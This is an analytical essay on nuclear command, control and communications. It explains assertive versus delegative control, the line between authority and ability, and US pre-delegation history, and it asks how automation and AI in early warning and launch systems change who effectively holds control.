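# Assertive and Delegative Nuclear Command, and Where Automation Falls

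## How nuclear weapons are commanded, and where machines take part

A state with nuclear weapons needs a way to decide whether to use them, a way to send that decision to the crews who hold them, and some assurance that the weapons won't go off without it. The people, procedures and equipment that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In the United States, NC3 connects the president to more than 3,700 weapons through more than 200 separate programs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of 30 officials and specialists.

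The political scientist Peter Feaver divided ways of commanding nuclear weapons into two broad kinds. Under assertive control, political leaders keep nuclear use in their own hands until they choose to order it. Under delegative control, they entrust it, wholly or on conditions, to military commanders. Both definitions assume that people grant this authority and that people receive it. But machines already do part of the work, and armed forces are considering artificial intelligence (AI) for more of it. Placing a machine in Feaver's scheme requires knowing what a nuclear order consists of and who carries out each step. The American system is a good place to start because former commanders have described it publicly and in detail.

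### A nuclear order, step by step

Only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons, a power specialists call sole authority. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* traces its first formal statement to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the president. The Defense Department reaffirmed the rule in a 2024 report to Congress. The rule rests largely on policy tradition and on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The president need not consult anyone and may go ahead even if every adviser objects.

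The armed forces and the officials around them do everything else. By statute, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commands. One of these, Strategic Command (STRATCOM), is responsible for nuclear operations and NC3. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, commands no forces. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, given before he took over STRATCOM, Correll described the chairman as an adviser through whom messages to the commanders normally pass.

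Work on a nuclear strike order starts years before anyone gives one. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should do if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions. Planners then pick targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. The result is a menu of strike options called the "black book." A military aide who travels with the president carries it in a briefcase. STRATCOM keeps the menu current. Greg Weaver, a former planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that if Russia dismantles some missile silos, the planners remove them from the option that covers them.

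If an adversary fires missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to STRATCOM in Omaha, to the US-Canadian warning command NORAD in Colorado Springs, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at STRATCOM and NORAD judge how confident they are that an attack is under way and report to their commanders. Ground radars can pick up the missiles roughly ten minutes after launch. Their confirmation is valuable because radar and infrared sensors rely on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to corrupt both. Even then, Weaver said, the teams can be very confident but almost never certain, and a president in a hurry might decide before the radar data arrives.

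Officers then hold a conference call, usually adding more senior people as the evidence firms up, though in a massive surprise attack they would probably bring in the president immediately. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference," which a senior officer at the Pentagon center runs. The head of STRATCOM would probably brief the president on the options. The president can pick one, wait for the missiles to land before deciding, or ask for a new option. Planners can put together a new option fairly quickly if it involves few weapons, but not if it involves hundreds. Experts estimate that less than ten minutes would be available for all of this.

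To give the order, the president identifies himself with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit." The code only shows the command center that the person on the line is the president. It does not launch any weapons, contrary to a common belief. The center then converts the order into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time, codes to authenticate the order, and codes to unlock the missiles and warheads. Sending the message takes about a minute.

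The launch crews compare the authentication codes with those on a sealed card from their own safe. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part, and the missiles are ready some 15 minutes after the order. Land-based missiles can leave in as little as two minutes. Five two-officer crews together look after a squadron of 50 land-based missiles. They enter the number of the strike plan into launch computers, which target the missiles accordingly, and turn their keys at the set time. Each crew's turn counts as a vote, and two votes are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the missiles, which nobody can recall afterward.

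All of this assumes that the military wakes the president about an attack. In Senate testimony in 2017, Feaver distinguished this from the case where the president wakes the military and asks for a strike that no attack has prompted. The steps would be much the same, but without the time pressure. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that officers would then ask what was happening and why they were having the conversation. They also have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order. How far that duty reaches is hard to say, because the limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, outside a declared war, are unclear. In practice, the check depends on whether officers have time to ask questions and are willing to ask them.

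In American nuclear command, the president alone has the authority, or permission, to order nuclear use, but no single person has the ability, or physical means, to carry it out. A president alone with the biscuit cannot fire anything, and a crew at its console lacks the unlocking codes until the message arrives. The system depends on keeping authority and ability apart and joining them fast when a valid order comes.

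### Always, never, and civilian control

So much machinery is needed to meet two demands. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and they must never go off by accident or without authorization. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because steps that serve one demand often harm the other. The two-vote rule is a compromise between them. Requiring all five missile crews to vote for a launch would make a wrongful one less likely, but a single crew that was dead or doubted the order could then block a rightful one.

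The measures on each side are called positive and negative control. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) uses "positive control" for measures that ensure the weapons can always be used exactly as ordered. These include the aircraft that can take over from a destroyed command center and even launch land-based missiles from the air. Negative control ensures that no one can use the weapons without the president's explicit authorization, and it includes the sealed cards and the coded locks on weapons.

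In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter comparing nuclear with cyber command, Feaver and Geers added a third demand, which turned the dilemma into a "trilemma." They held that civilian control of nuclear weapons should be far stricter than conventional forces need. This demand overlaps with "never," since no civilian chose an unauthorized launch, but it also covers some authorized launches. An officer who fires under a valid standing permission breaks no rule, even though no elected leader has decided on that particular launch.

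Pre-delegation, in which a president gives named commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, brings all three demands into conflict. It serves "always" by keeping retaliation possible if an attack kills the president or cuts communications with him. The commander must therefore already hold everything a valid order needs, because a lock that requires a code from above could prevent retaliation. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander can therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. "Never" then depends on that officer's integrity, and the decision about when to use the weapons passes from a civilian to a soldier.

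### Fixed rules, learned models, and four kinds of work

Automation, in the broad sense, is a machine performing a function that a person would otherwise perform. In a rule-based system, programmers write explicit rules, such as one that raises an alarm when a reading passes a set value. In a learned model, developers supply large amounts of data and a training procedure, and the model's behavior comes from patterns in that data. The Federation of American Scientists drew the same distinction and warned that learned models can produce results their designers did not anticipate, in ways that even experts often cannot explain. When a rule-based system fails because a rule was badly chosen or its author did not foresee a situation, an investigator can usually find the rule and the person who wrote it, but a learned model may have no such rule to find.

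A narrower division is between predictive and generative models. Predictive models classify, forecast or flag anomalies, for example by sorting missile tracks from clutter. Generative models produce text, images or other new material, as a chatbot would if it drafted strike options.

The jobs a machine might do in nuclear command are of roughly four kinds:

- **Sensing** covers detecting launches, tracking objects, combining data from several sensors and discarding false signals.
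- **Advising** covers assessing what the data means, estimating an adversary's intentions, and drafting or ranking options.
- **Locking** covers blocking the use of a weapon until the right code arrives.
- **Executing** covers carrying the order out, from transmitting the message to targeting and firing the missiles.

Machines do some of the executing in the United States today. Launch computers set the targets once the crew has typed in the plan, but people still choose the plan and turn the keys. How a machine works doesn't determine which job it does. A simple timer could in principle fire a missile, while an elaborate neural network might only clean up radar data. The line between sensing and advising is also blurry, since software that attaches a confidence score to a track has begun to advise the warning officer on how to interpret it.

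### What AI does in NC3 today

Most of the AI that the United States is known to use in nuclear command is the older, rule-based kind, and most of it is used for sensing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, it is used mainly in early warning and signals processing, for example to fuse data from several command centers. Participants thought the government was probably also exploring machine learning, but were unsure whether anyone was considering generative AI. More than a year later, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gave a similar account of early warning, describing systems that detect and track possible launches semi-automatically and leave human operators to interpret the result.

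Machine-learning models are moving closer to that work. Agahi noted that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp wrote that AI is also entering the cybersecurity of NC3. But they thought nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses in planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

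Official plans sound more ambitious. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making," which Hays took as a sign of growing momentum. Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision. Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that Correll, Cotton's successor, listed modernizing NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks at the command's 2026 symposium. Correll listed these as separate items, so his remarks are weaker evidence than a statement that AI is going into NC3.

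Other projects involve nuclear weapons but not the decision to use them. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports that the Air Force wants a single AI interface for maintaining its Minuteman III missiles because the data is now spread across 60 disconnected systems. An error in the interface could ground a missile or hide a fault, but it would not cause a false warning of attack.

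In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office, asked companies for proposals on a project that comes closer to the warning chain. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for software that fuses satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence into a running account of space and missile threats, and displays data within five seconds of its arrival. The software should feed both human operators and automated command systems, and its alerts, each with a confidence score, should be able to support "automated workflows" as well as analysts. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, covered the call as a missile-defense story, and calling it a nuclear command program would be a stretch. But missile defense and nuclear warning overlap. Correll told the senators that STRATCOM and Space Command were working together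 on the needs of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, including the integrated warning and attack assessment that a nuclear decision would also draw on.

Much of American NC3 was too old in 2025 to run modern AI in operations, according to the workshop's participants, who saw a chance to settle where AI belongs before the new systems arrive. They knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to use it. The president's employment guidance is classified, as are many details of nuclear operations, so the lack of public evidence for a learned model in the live warning chain is only weak evidence that none is there.

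If such a model were in use, it might mark a track as 95 percent likely to be a missile. A warning officer would pass the figure up, and a president with a few minutes left might order a strike. The president would still have sole authority, but someone would have chosen the model's training data and set its alarm threshold, perhaps years earlier and without this situation in mind. If a machine performs one step in a nuclear order, has the leader kept control, given it away, or given it to someone unseen?

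## What assertive and delegative control mean

Feaver set out the distinction in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons. In *Beyond the Rubicon* (2019), the political scientist Arceneaux quotes Feaver's description of delegative control as "a bequeathal of de facto power to an otherwise subordinate element." "De facto" means power in practice, whatever the written orders provide. "Otherwise subordinate" means that those who receive this power remain under orders in everything else, so a general with delegated control of nuclear weapons is still subordinate to the president in other matters.

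In Arceneaux's summary, the two kinds of control differ in who holds the weapons as well as who decides on their use. Under delegative control, officers in the field hold the weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep physical custody of the arsenal, for instance by storing warheads away from missiles. An assertive system has more steps between a decision and a launch, which gives an enemy more time and more places to disrupt it. A delegative system has fewer steps, so there is less to stop an accident or an officer acting alone.

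The difference shows most clearly when an attack cuts leaders off from their forces. An assertive system tends to "fail safe," meaning that crews who receive no orders don't fire. A delegative system tends to "fail deadly," because its crews can fire without orders and are likely to do so. Arceneaux distinguishes failing safe from "failing impotent." No weapon is launched in either case, but a system that fails safe is designed to hold fire, while one that fails impotent was meant to retaliate but couldn't.

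Feaver extended the scheme to newer nuclear states in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992/93). Reliable data on those states was scarce, so he reasoned from general principles and left others to test his claims, including his predictions about which governments would choose which kind of control. Arceneaux quotes him as asking how a nuclear organization "might in fact behave, particularly during a crisis," which its official doctrine may not reveal. Pure cases are rare, and Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, treated assertive and delegative control as two ends of a spectrum.

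### Permission and physical means

The "power" in Feaver's phrase could mean authority or ability. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compared the nine nuclear-armed states and found that in most if not all of them, authority is held much higher in the chain of command than ability.

The usual way to manage that gap is a two-person rule, which divides the ability to act among several people. Lewis and Tertrais describe several versions. Two people may have to act at the same moment or enter separate halves of a code. A second official may have to stand beside the person giving the order and verify it. One chain of command may carry orders for the missiles and another for the warheads.

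Codes differ in the same way. An authentication code proves that the person giving an order has the right to give it, while an enabling code unlocks a missile or a warhead. The code on the American president's card is an authentication code, and the launch message sent to the crews contains both kinds. If a weapon needs no enabling code, a crew that ignored a missing authentication code could still fire it.

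The ability to use nuclear weapons can exist without the authority to use them. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) points out that during much of the early Cold War, American bomber crews on airborne alert were physically able to drop their bombs but had no general permission to do so.

Writers have not always made clear whether they mean the authority to launch or the physical ability to do so. In 2015 Arceneaux wrote of authority passing to lower levels of leadership, but by 2019 was classifying states by who has the ability, because the weapons' custodians can cause an unauthorized launch only if they are physically able to. That is a sensible choice for studying accidents and rogue officers, but it means that a country can count as delegative even though its laws reserve every decision for the head of government.

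A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed. Some PALs disable the weapon after repeated wrong guesses. A related device, the permissive enable system, blocks the launch but does not lock the warhead. Narang cautions that specialists have always expected PALs only to delay a determined custodian.

According to *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux, 2021), a system with locks on its weapons is assertive only if the procedures for handling codes strictly keep local commanders from using the weapons without political approval. If those commanders can open the locks without asking anyone, the system is delegative. Two arsenals with identical hardware could therefore fall at opposite ends of Feaver's spectrum.

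### Why positive and negative control are a different pair

Assertive and delegative control describe who holds control, while positive and negative control describe what a measure is for. Positive control ensures proper use, and negative control prevents any other use. Every nuclear state needs both positive and negative control, and either can be placed high or low in the chain of command. A hardened radio link that carries the president's order through an attack is positive control held by the leader. Pre-delegation is also positive control, but it gives the decision to a commander. A lock whose code only the leader holds is negative control at the top. Requiring four people to take part in a launch from an American submarine is also negative control, but it involves no politician.

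Even so, specialists often treat the two pairs as interchangeable. The political scientist Jordan Seng proposed replacing Feaver's "delegative" and "assertive" with "positive" and "negative", respectively. Arceneaux kept Feaver's terms, partly because he found that authors, including Seng, used "positive" and "negative" inconsistently.

Narang similarly conflates the pairs. He writes that states favoring negative control design their forces to fail safe without central input, and scholars class them as assertive. States favoring positive control design their forces to fail deadly, and scholars class most of them as delegative. This is roughly true for a poor state with fragile radio links, since handing over the means early may be the only way to keep its weapons usable.

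It works less well for China, which Narang places at the assertive extreme. Chinese leaders plan to absorb a nuclear attack, reach their surviving missile units and have them retaliate. That takes a great deal of positive control, all of it from the center. Narang concludes that such a state needs communications good enough to maintain "positive and negative control through the entire spectrum of conflict." Positive control is therefore not just another name for delegation. A state can increase reliability by delegating, but it can also do so by improving its communications and keeping the decision at the center.

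### When the weapons become usable

Narang wrote the essay mainly to correct how he had used the assertive/delegative distinction. He had classified states by it in an earlier book, and he came to think that this treated their peacetime condition as permanent. He argued that every state has to cede the ability to use nuclear weapons at some point, since somebody has to fire them, so the useful question is when it does so.

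Some states delegate control in peacetime because they trust their crews and procedures enough to accept the risk, as the United States did during the Cold War and Britain did. A state might also delegate because it fears its communications wouldn't survive the first attack. Narang doubts that any state is in that position today, though he thinks Pakistan may have been briefly, after it tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and then fought India in the Kargil War without a dedicated nuclear command system. States that trust their crews and procedures risk becoming complacent. In 2007, as Arceneaux recounts, the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear weapons from North Dakota to Louisiana and left them unprotected on a runway for about ten hours before anyone noticed.

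Narang extends his judgment of the United States to the present, but this is harder to reconcile with current American practice. His examples come from the Cold War: submarines whose crews could fire without hearing from Washington, bombers on alert, and short-range weapons in Europe that had few controls until PALs arrived in the 1960s. Former officers say that today's crews have to wait for the unlocking codes in the launch message.

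Other states keep assertive control in peacetime but shift to delegative control early in a crisis. Narang hypothesizes that Pakistan, North Korea and possibly India belong in this group. Kim Jong Un, for example, has signaled that he alone controls North Korea's arsenal, but he might lose contact with his missile units soon after a war began. If he wants them to retaliate anyway, he has to enable them to do so before he loses contact.

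A few states might wait until the middle of a war to delegate. Israel in the 1970s and South Africa in the 1980s had what Narang calls catalytic strategies, which aimed to draw the United States in on their side by revealing or testing a weapon. Israel's defense minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly ordered nuclear forces moved during the 1973 war so that Washington would notice. South Africa kept its six weapons in pieces and planned to show them to Western officials or set one off as a demonstration if it was losing. But Narang thinks it unlikely that Israel delegated anything, and he says a catalytic state might never give its armed forces the ability to use the weapons, so these states don't fit well with the claim that every state delegates eventually.

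China is Narang's example of a state that delegates only late in a war. Its leaders would probably hand over the means to fire only together with the order to fire. This case shows how far Narang has stretched the word "delegate," because a missile unit that receives a warhead and a launch order together has nothing left to decide. Its leaders have assigned it a task and supplied the tools, much as they would for any other military operation. Narang says openly that he means the ability to fire, regardless of who has the authority, and in that sense his claim is true of any state that fires a weapon. But his usage omits Feaver's implication that leaders have entrusted someone with a decision.

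Arceneaux developed the same idea into a typology with three kinds. In his terms, delegative control hands over the ability to use nuclear weapons in peacetime, conditional control does so early in a crisis, and assertive control does so late in one. He classifies a state by whether its procedures centralize the decision, whether it keeps warheads assembled and close to their missiles, and what locks it uses. He kept the old names for the two ends so that his findings would connect with earlier research. Readers therefore have to check which meaning of "delegative" an author has in mind.

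Conditional control, the new category, creates two risks during a crisis, when each side is most likely to misread the other. Moving warheads to missiles can look like preparation for an attack and might provoke one. Officers also suddenly gain a large say over nuclear operations, which makes it easier for those operations to depart from national policy.

Timing can affect how a country is classified. In 2015 Arceneaux classed Pakistan as strongly delegative, citing weapons that its forces could assemble quickly, weak technical locks, and reports that field commanders would receive authority to fire during a military crisis. Four years later Narang said that describing Pakistan as purely delegative was inaccurate, because its weapons appear to be under tight control until a crisis starts. The two accounts agree on much of the evidence but differ mainly on whether to classify the arsenal by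 its ordinary condition or by what would happen in an emergency. A country may also need more than one classification. Narang suggests that India might keep its land-based missiles under central control to the end, while its submarine crews would be able to fire from the moment they left port.

### When soldiers govern

Feaver developed his scheme for a country where elected civilians command the armed forces. Pakistan has had long periods of military rule since its nuclear program began, during which a general asserted or delegated control. Arceneaux therefore defined assertive control as control by the political leadership, civilian or military.

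Feaver's article had combined how much control the center keeps over units in the field with whether the armed forces obey civilians. Arceneaux separated the two in his dissertation so that researchers could test whether a country's civil-military relations cause it to choose assertive control. They can't test this if obedience to civilians is already part of the definition of "assertive."

The demand for civilian control that Feaver and Geers added to the always/never dilemma needs its own test, because a state can meet or fail it at any point on the assertive/delegative spectrum. A military ruler who kept every warhead in one vault and every code in his own safe would have assertive control in Arceneaux's sense but no civilian control. Central control can also change hands without any change in the arrangements at lower levels. Arceneaux judged in 2015 that Pakistan's civilians had some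 oversight in peacetime but that the army could push them out of the decision. If it did, the weapons might stay locked in the same depots, with the codes in the same hierarchy, but no elected leader would have any say in their use.

### Two scales, and a machine that fits them badly

Arceneaux took two further scales from Seng, which bring machines into the analysis. At the central end of the central-peripheral scale, commanders must report to political leaders and request permission before they launch, while at the peripheral end, launch authority is pre-delegated. Arceneaux places a state on this scale by looking at how it stores its weapons and what locks it puts on them. India in 2015 was near the central end. Civilian agencies stored most of the warheads separately from the missiles, and arming a warhead required two codes from civilian authorities, entered at the same time.

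The other scale runs from pre-specification to flexibility. A state can write detailed procedures for each contingency or leave commanders to work out what to do. Arceneaux counts pre-specification as assertive because leaders who settle the response in advance leave subordinates less to decide. India also scored as assertive on this scale because it tried to define how command would pass from one person to another in any circumstances. Seng objected to heavy pre-specification because crises are unpredictable, so the procedures may not suit the one that occurs.

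The two scales gave matching results for India and Pakistan, but they can disagree. An example is an automatic launcher that fires if its sensors detect nuclear explosions on home soil and it has received no signal from the capital for an hour. It is as assertive as possible on the pre-specification scale, because the leaders fixed the response in advance and no officer can add to it or soften it. Yet it looks delegative on the central-peripheral scale. Nobody requests permission at the time of launch, and the leaders gave up the means to fire when they switched the machine on.

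A leader who turns on an automated launcher only in a crisis, and can turn it off again, delegates less control than one who leaves it running for years. It also matters whether the launcher fires the missiles itself or passes permission to officers who then decide. Lewis and Tertrais describe Russia's Perimetr, often confused with a fully automatic "dead hand," as a system that someone has to switch on and that still has a person in the decision.

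Orders to human commanders can produce the same split. The more precisely a president spells out the conditions of a pre-delegation, the less the commander has to decide, but he still launches without asking anyone. An automatic launcher is the extreme case, because it removes the commander's judgment altogether.

Arceneaux's own work reveals a further problem with treating pre-specification as assertive. In 2015 he took standard operating procedures as a sign of assertive control. In 2021 he argued that military organizations prefer delegative control partly because it lets them develop such procedures themselves and depend less on senior leaders in a crisis. Both can be true, because whose control the procedures strengthen depends on who wrote them. Detailed procedures written by the general staff bind officers in the field, but may bind them to the general staff's wishes rather than the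 president's.

The same goes for a machine. If a head of government chose the one-hour limit in the example and understood what it would do, the launcher carries out that leader's decision. If an engineer chose the limit and no leader looked at it, the response is still fixed in advance, but not by the leader. A learned model may have no written response for anyone to look at. Its developers can freeze its behavior before it enters service even though nobody has decided what it should do in each contingency.

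### Four questions, worked on three weapons

A single label hides too much of this. These four questions separate what the labels run together, and they apply equally well to a crew, a lock or a computer:

1. Who may use the weapon?
2. Who can use it?
3. From when?
4. How much is left to judgment?

The first two come from the difference between authority and ability, the third from Narang and Arceneaux, and the fourth from Seng's scale of pre-specification. The table applies them to three weapons.

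| | British missile submarine on patrol | Chinese land-based warhead in central storage | Pakistani Nasr battlefield missile in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may?** | The prime minister; perhaps the captain, if contact with the government is lost | The chairman of the Central Military Commission | The national command authority; reportedly field commanders as well |
| **Who can?** | The crew | Nobody in the field until a unit has both warhead and missile | Probably the unit that holds it |
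| **From when?** | The start of the patrol, in peacetime | The order to launch, possibly after a nuclear attack on China | Early in the crisis, once assembled and sent out |
| **How much judgment?** | Little while contact lasts; after that, it depends on a sealed letter | Very little | A great deal, if contact is lost |

Information about the British system is fairly open. Narang reports that the submarine carries everything needed to launch its Trident missiles, so the crew needs no code from ashore. According to Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, the United States offered Britain PALs, but Britain declined them, preferring to trust its officers not to fire without political authorization. Each prime minister also writes a letter, kept in a safe on board, for use if the government no longer exists to give an order. The contents are secret, so outsiders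 can't tell how much they leave to the captain. The system is plainly delegative in ability, but assertive in authority as long as the prime minister can reach the submarine.

In China's traditional arrangement, missile units hold missiles but no warheads. China keeps the warheads in a central depot and several smaller storage sites, where, Arceneaux writes, a political commissar oversees them and releases them only on instructions from the top leadership. Narang writes that every step up in alert evidently needs the approval of the commission's chairman, and that the forces practice joining warheads to missiles under simulated nuclear attack. Scholars whom Arceneaux cites report that any failed verification step automatically aborts a launch. These controls may not apply to the whole Chinese arsenal. Narang expected China's submarines to carry assembled weapons before they left port, which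 would make control of those weapons more like Britain's.

The Nasr answers are the least certain. Pakistan appears to store these short-range missiles disassembled or otherwise unready in peacetime. Narang expects it to assemble them once the Indian army mobilizes and to prepare to move them to the rear edge of the battlefield, possibly with few physical controls left. He says Pakistan might instead hold them back in secure places until late in a war. Pakistan has developed its own equivalent of PALs, but Arceneaux notes that its forces may bypass them in a crisis. Formally, the national command authority would still have to approve each launch. But if the radios failed, a brigadier with a battery would have to judge for himself whether the Indian advance threatened Pakistan's existence. Narang remarks that Pakistan might then have ten red lines, one for each such brigadier.

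The British captain and the Pakistani brigadier can both fire without help from above, so once the crisis has begun, an analyst looking only at ability would class their weapons together. They differ in when they gain that ability, and they may differ just as much in what they have to decide. Suppose the British prime minister's letter contained a plain order to retaliate if certain signs confirmed that the government was gone. The captain would then have to judge little more than whether the signs were present. A machine could check for the same signs and fire under the same order, starting on the same day of the patrol. The main change would be that the ability to fire passed from a group of people, any of whom might hesitate or refuse, to a device and to anyone able to tamper with it or feed it a false signal.

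## Orders given in advance, to commanders and to machines

A leader who might be killed before ordering retaliation has to give instructions in advance. American presidents gave senior commanders permission to act without them. British prime ministers leave a letter of instructions for the submarine captain. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to carry a launch order to its missiles after an attack had destroyed the high command. Each arrangement reduces the leader's control to improve the chance of retaliation. The arrangements give that control to different people, and Perimeter also assigns some of the work to equipment.

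### Eisenhower's permission

President Dwight Eisenhower's first advance authorization, in April 1956, allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons, under stated conditions, against aircraft attacking the United States, its territories or its coastal approaches. A second, on May 22, 1957, added defense against attacks from the sea, defense of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States itself, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, an analysis by James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council. The second authorization would take effect only once the Defense Department had drafted detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them, which took until late 1959.

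Eisenhower partly caused the delay by repeatedly tightening the drafts. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes a meeting in June 1958 at which the president objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out," though he accepted that the need for speed might require "greater delegation." His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that allies who learned of the instructions might try to restrict the use of American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower planned to keep the document secret by having six or seven commanders read it and each certify that he had shown it to nobody else.

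The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* passed the permission to the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers. The chiefs called it an emergency measure, needed because an attack might disrupt communications, and made the commander responsible for ensuring that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation." The authority lasted only until he could reach the president or someone empowered to act for the president. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States itself, the chiefs expected the president to know about as much as the Pentagon did and to give the order personally. The exception applied only if a nuclear attack had occurred, officers had confirmed it by procedures the president had approved, and nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs. Censors have blacked out the text that follows these conditions.

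The scope of the instructions depended heavily on what counted as an attack. The draft that Lay examined defined it as a major assault posing "an immediate and vital military threat" to the country or its main forces, but its examples were broader. They included a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet Union or one of its allies. Lay asked whether, in a Middle Eastern war, it might belong to someone else. He also noted that permission to hit all the attacking forces, including those on Soviet territory, could turn defense into retaliation once long-range weapons were involved. An engineer writing conditions for an automatic launcher would face the same difficulties, but Eisenhower's instructions at least went to experienced officers, who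 might recognize a case that the drafters had got wrong.

The commanders of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic were among those who received the authority. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven commanders, all of three- or four-star rank, held it between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s. The 1957 authorization had allowed the authority to be extended further down where necessary, to the commanders of individual field armies, fleets and air forces. Eisenhower became uneasy about this. Records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, show that in December 1958 he did not want the authority to reach someone like the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval.

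Lyndon Johnson renewed the instructions in March 1964. That September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, condensed them to a page in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). Two of the four emergencies Bundy described were defensive: a nuclear attack from air or space, and an imminent missile attack from the sea. A commander facing either could act without calling the president if the delay would let the attack through, but he could hit only military targets in the air or at sea.

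The remaining emergencies were a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on its forces at sea or abroad. In either case, a commander had to make every effort to contact the president, though he did not have to sacrifice forces under assault abroad to do so. If he could not reach the president, he could answer an attack on the United States with a strategic attack on the Soviet Union. He could answer an assault abroad only by striking the hostile forces, not the Soviet Union itself. Commanders therefore had the most freedom where the weapons would do the least harm to civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using them against purely military targets was much less serious.

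Bundy wrote his summary during an election campaign. Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, had raised the subject, and Johnson had denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. The instructions did not become public until the early 1980s, so for more than twenty years elected civilians controlled a policy that voters could not judge.

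### Furtherance and its revision

By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Johnson's advisers told him on October 14, 1968, that the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack came and the president was dead or missing. The advisers wanted commanders to be able to limit the response and to direct it at one country alone, since the attack might be small or accidental. They also wanted commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the revision the next day.

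This description of the old orders is hard to reconcile with Bundy's. In 1964 Bundy had mentioned only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation, and had told Johnson that the reply to an assault abroad would stop short of Soviet territory. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) offers an explanation for the part about China. The nuclear war plan of the early 1960s allowed a president to withhold the attack from any country on the target list, but the Furtherance instructions apparently contained no explicit exemption for China. If Burr is right, perhaps nobody ever decided that a commander should attack China for something the Soviet Union had done. Planners had put both countries on the list, and both would remain targets if there was no president to exempt one.

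The revision reduced one danger by giving commanders more to decide. The old orders specified the response for any commander who could confirm the attack. With the new ones, he had to work out who was responsible, how large the attack was and perhaps whether it was a mistake, with the president gone and communications failing. This moved the orders from pre-specification toward flexibility on Seng's scale, a change Arceneaux would count as more delegative. Johnson's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs, evidently thought a general's judgment on the day was less risky than the rigid plan.

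The new instructions also went beyond the few people Eisenhower had in mind. They specified how the "personal authority" of the commanders with the largest nuclear responsibilities would pass to someone else if the commander was unavailable. This was a sensible precaution, since an attack that killed the president might well kill the generals too, but it meant the decision might fall to a deputy whom no president had considered for the job.

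It is unclear whether the United States later revoked these permissions. Feaver and Geers write that in 1976 it reportedly planned to revoke some, if not all, of them. But Blair wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that versions of the permissions had existed until at least the mid-1980s and were presumably still in effect. Both could be right if the revocation was partial. American planners were still worried about the problem in 1978, when a Defense Science Board study concluded that a president caught in Washington could either command the forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, but not both.

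Burr in 2012, and Feaver and Geers in 2017, could not tell from public records whether any pre-delegation survived. A Strategic Command email from December 2017, described by the Nautilus Institute, bases nuclear release on the laws about who may exercise the president's powers. This suggests that the command looks first for a lawful successor, but it doesn't rule out secret instructions for when nobody can find one.

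### The case for trusting commanders, and the case against

Feaver and Geers defend pre-delegation mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. Under the laws of succession, the presidency passes to the vice president, then the leaders of the two houses of Congress, then the cabinet. Following this order could take too long in a nuclear war, and few of these people would be ready to run one. Command could instead "devolve" to the secretary of defense and then down the military ranks. That would be quicker, but its legal basis is weak, and if communications kept failing and returning, several people might believe they were in charge.

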